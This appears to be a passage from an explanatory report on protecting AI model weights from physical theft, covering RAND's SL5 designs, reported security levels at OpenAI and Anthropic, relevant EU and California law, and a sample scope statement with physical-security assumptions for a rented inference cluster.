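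At the other end of the scale, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities that would do little besides run trained models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check the protocols between the parts. They would also keep features to a minimum so that an attacker has fewer flaws to find.

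The facility restricts physical access, has limited connections and runs fixed software. RAND says these constraints limit its general use, and recommends the facility for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND also says organisations could build such facilities today with proven technology. A company with millions of customers and frequent software updates would find the constraints much harder to accept than a government agency.

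### Why the SL5 Standard starts with buildings and chips

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the SL5 Standard for a non-profit task force that includes engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The preliminary draft, dated March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Six months is enough time to change software, but not to build new walls or redesign a chip. Adding security features to accelerators takes years, so a developer has to approach the manufacturers while they are still planning the chip.

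Thiergart and colleagues draw on ICD 705 for the building, the American rules for rooms where intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive information. Any system with network access to the protected weights has to be in a hardened area called a Red Zone.

| Measure in the SL5 Standard | Physical attack that it makes harder |
|---|---|
| Walls, floor and ceiling that form one unbroken barrier, normally without windows | Breaking in |
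| Two interlocking doors at every entrance, with several checks of identity | Following an employee inside or borrowing a badge |
| Two authorised people present at all times, and an escort for everyone else, including suppliers | Copying weights or attaching a device while alone |
| Motion sensors, with an alarm response within 5 minutes for material in the open and 15 minutes for material in approved containers | Theft while the room is empty |
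| Radio shielding, conditioned power and a ban on wireless devices | Measuring signals from outside, or sending data out by radio |
| Hardened, alarmed conduits for cables that leave the room | Tapping a cable |
| Tamper protection around the accelerator's processor cores and memory | Probing the chip |

Not every site needs all of these. Thiergart and colleagues say the right choice depends on whether a developer fears only the theft of weights and keys or also sabotage and the theft of research ideas. ICD 705 also requires soundproofing, for example, which protects conversations much more than weights.

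No single measure is enough. In five minutes, a thief with a portable drive that writes a gigabyte per second could copy 300 gigabytes, about 8 percent of the 3.6-terabyte model in Brown and colleagues' example. But the thief could pull a drive out of the server in less time, so the alarm has to be combined with locks and encryption.

The last row of the table depends on the chip manufacturers, and none of them promises the protection that SL5 requires. NVIDIA claims to cover simple physical attacks, such as recording traffic on a link, so Thiergart and colleagues are a little too broad when they write that commercial threat models for accelerators exclude physical attacks.

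The standard also shows how a network control can create a new physical risk. It puts systems that can read the weights into "Weight Enclaves", each in a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Transfers too large for that limit have to travel on encrypted drives. Couriers would then routinely carry copies of the model between buildings, and a thief who stole a drive would need only the key to read the weights. A provider that tightens its egress limits should therefore check what its staff start carrying by hand.

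Neither the SL5 Standard nor RAND's data-centre design fits an ordinary public chatbot. The standard's network supports research, training and internal use, but lacks the outside connections a public API needs. The standard is mainly meant for a company close to automating AI research, because by then the model may be worth more as a researcher inside the company than as a product. A provider could keep its most dangerous model in such a facility and serve weaker ones from ordinary servers, but the weaker models would still need their own threat model.

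### Does the exclusion make the problem easier or only smaller?

Researchers can reasonably leave physical theft out because doing so lets them solve the rest of the problem. Rinberg and colleagues can limit the leak in bits because, under that assumption, the weights have only one way out. Nobody knows how to calculate a similar limit for a technician with physical access. RAND similarly narrowed its 2024 study to weights alone, partly because they are easier to protect than a model's architecture or training data.

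Limiting what a state can get past the verifier helps even if the state can recruit someone who works in the building, because it forces the state to use that person. Agents can get caught, change sides or lead investigators back to whoever sent them, while a state whose network attack fails may lose only some software and time. The benefit depends on how hard it is to place or recruit someone, which can't be determined from the network analysis.

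A second argument for the exclusion is that the two problems need different skills. Someone who studies rounding errors in GPUs is unlikely to know much about alarm systems, and SP 800-53 puts physical protection, personnel and communications into separate families. But an organisation using the catalogue applies all the families to the same system. Two analyses can both be right and still miss a theft that combines taking an encrypted drive with leaking a few hundred bits. The problem is worse in a rented building, where the physical security experts work for another company and may not know what the other group assumed.

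Remote attacks are also easier to repeat than burglaries, since the same malware can work against thousands of companies, while each break-in needs people on the spot. This is a good reason for most businesses to spend more on network security than on guards, but a weaker one for a company with one of the world's most capable models. A thief who wants that model needs to succeed only once, and a state can easily send people.

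Better network defences also make physical theft more attractive. If stealing the weights over the network takes years, taking a drive from a poorly guarded building becomes a better option. According to the commentary on its August report, Anthropic similarly says that weight theft in general becomes more attractive by comparison as companies verify customers more strictly and make models harder to imitate.

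A research paper can reasonably leave out physical theft, as long as readers don't mistake its result for the security of a whole data centre. A company that tells regulators or customers that its weights are safe from states cannot do the same unless it has evidence about the physical security of every building that holds them.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, as saying they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

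In their reported replies, neither company mentions buildings or guards. In ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), OpenAI calls model security one of its main priorities and says it uses several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic says that stopping advanced state-backed attackers needs more investment and cooperation with government. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli account of the report, Anthropic has delayed its next training run by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and restricted the use of its development computers.

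Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, adds that Anthropic disputed how the newspaper described the assessments, because RAND had made them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Other accounts of the report leave this out. If RAND did lack that access, the ratings deserve some caution, especially on physical security, because an outsider can learn little about who enters a server room or what happens to broken drives.

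Anthropic's own documents nevertheless point to much the same level. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, but ASL-3, Anthropic's security standard for its most capable models, excludes from the threats it covers insiders who have access to the systems that process the weights, and even those who can only request temporary access. A literal reading of this exclusion could include a cloud company's technician. The standard also excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state.

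Anthropic counts physical attacks among the six categories it defends against, but it excludes the attackers who are best at them. None of the ten notable controls it lists is about buildings, though it may well have physical controls that it chose not to list. Rinberg and colleagues address state attackers but exclude physical theft. A company that relied on both documents would have no analysis of a state that sends someone into the data centre.

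Public information about the companies' physical security mostly concerns their offices. Constantin describes turnstiles and "tented spaces" at OpenAI, and a building for Meta's Superintelligence Lab that other staff cannot enter and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These measures protect conversations, laptops and passwords, but the weights are mostly in data centres, often in buildings the companies don't own.

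### What the law requires

Mehta reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said in response to the ratings that AI companies should "be required to do a lot more". Existing rules in Europe mention physical security, but California's do not.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to protect their most powerful general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure behind them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they comply, asks them to admit only necessary staff to places that hold the weights, and to inspect those places for unauthorised people and devices. Signatories may choose other measures that achieve the same aim. They must also say which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outsiders without state backing. They can still leave physical theft out of their network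 analysis, but they have to deal with it elsewhere.

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. That surely covers a technician who walks out with the weights on a drive, but the law doesn't mention buildings or set a minimum level of security. Developers must report a theft of weights to the state as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so they could lose a whole model from a rented building without having to report it as one.

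### A scope statement for a rented cluster

Suppose a developer rents a locked cage of inference servers from a cloud company and serves one model from it through an API. It uses egress limits and inference verification, keeps its verification server in a different building, and wants to stop criminal groups and insiders. Its scope statement might read:

> We assume an attacker can take complete control of the software on any inference server. We limit how fast that attacker can send the weights out through the API, but not through any other route. We rely on the six physical assumptions below, each with a named owner. We make no claim about operations by states, including the government of the country where the cluster is located.

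| Assumption | Who is responsible | Control | Evidence | What fails if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody removes a server or drive with readable weights | Cloud company's site manager for the cage; developer's security team for encryption | Locked cage, checks at the exit, encrypted drives with keys held elsewhere | Unannounced counts of servers and drives against the inventory | The thief has the whole model at once, and the leak limit no longer matters |
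| Nobody attaches or alters anything inside a running server | Cloud company's maintenance manager | Two people for every repair, cameras, numbered seals | Photographs of the seals before and after each visit; an explanation for every restart | A device can record weights or keys, and attestations may be false |
| Nobody copies weights to a portable drive | Developer's infrastructure team | Disabled ports, and a second person's approval for any access to the weights | Regular attempts by testers to copy a harmless file | An insider leaves with a complete, readable copy |
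| No broken or retired drive leaves in readable form | Cloud company's disposal manager | Encryption from first use, and destruction on site | Destruction records whose serial numbers match the inventory | A buyer or repair shop can read the weights |
| Hardware arrives unaltered | Cloud company's purchasing manager; developer's hardware team | Approved suppliers, sealed shipments, inspection on arrival | Serial numbers and software fingerprints that match the manufacturer's records | An attacker may already control the server, or have a hidden way out of it |
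| Nobody with access to the inference servers can also reach the verifier or the log | Developer's head of security | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers | Two access lists with no name in common | One insider can steal the weights and approve the false answers |

The developer needs the cloud company to accept its rows of the table in the contract, because a site manager who has never seen the table isn't responsible for anything in it. The developer also needs to see the underlying evidence, because a general certificate would not show, for example, that the seal on a particular server was intact after a repair.

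If the cloud company refuses to provide the evidence for a row in the table, the developer should bring that attack back into scope and list it as a known gap. It could then keep its most valuable model out of that building, or encrypt more and hold the keys elsewhere. The developer should review the table whenever it adds a site, changes supplier or deploys a much more capable model. If it later decides to defend against states, it will need stronger controls in every row and probably a different building.
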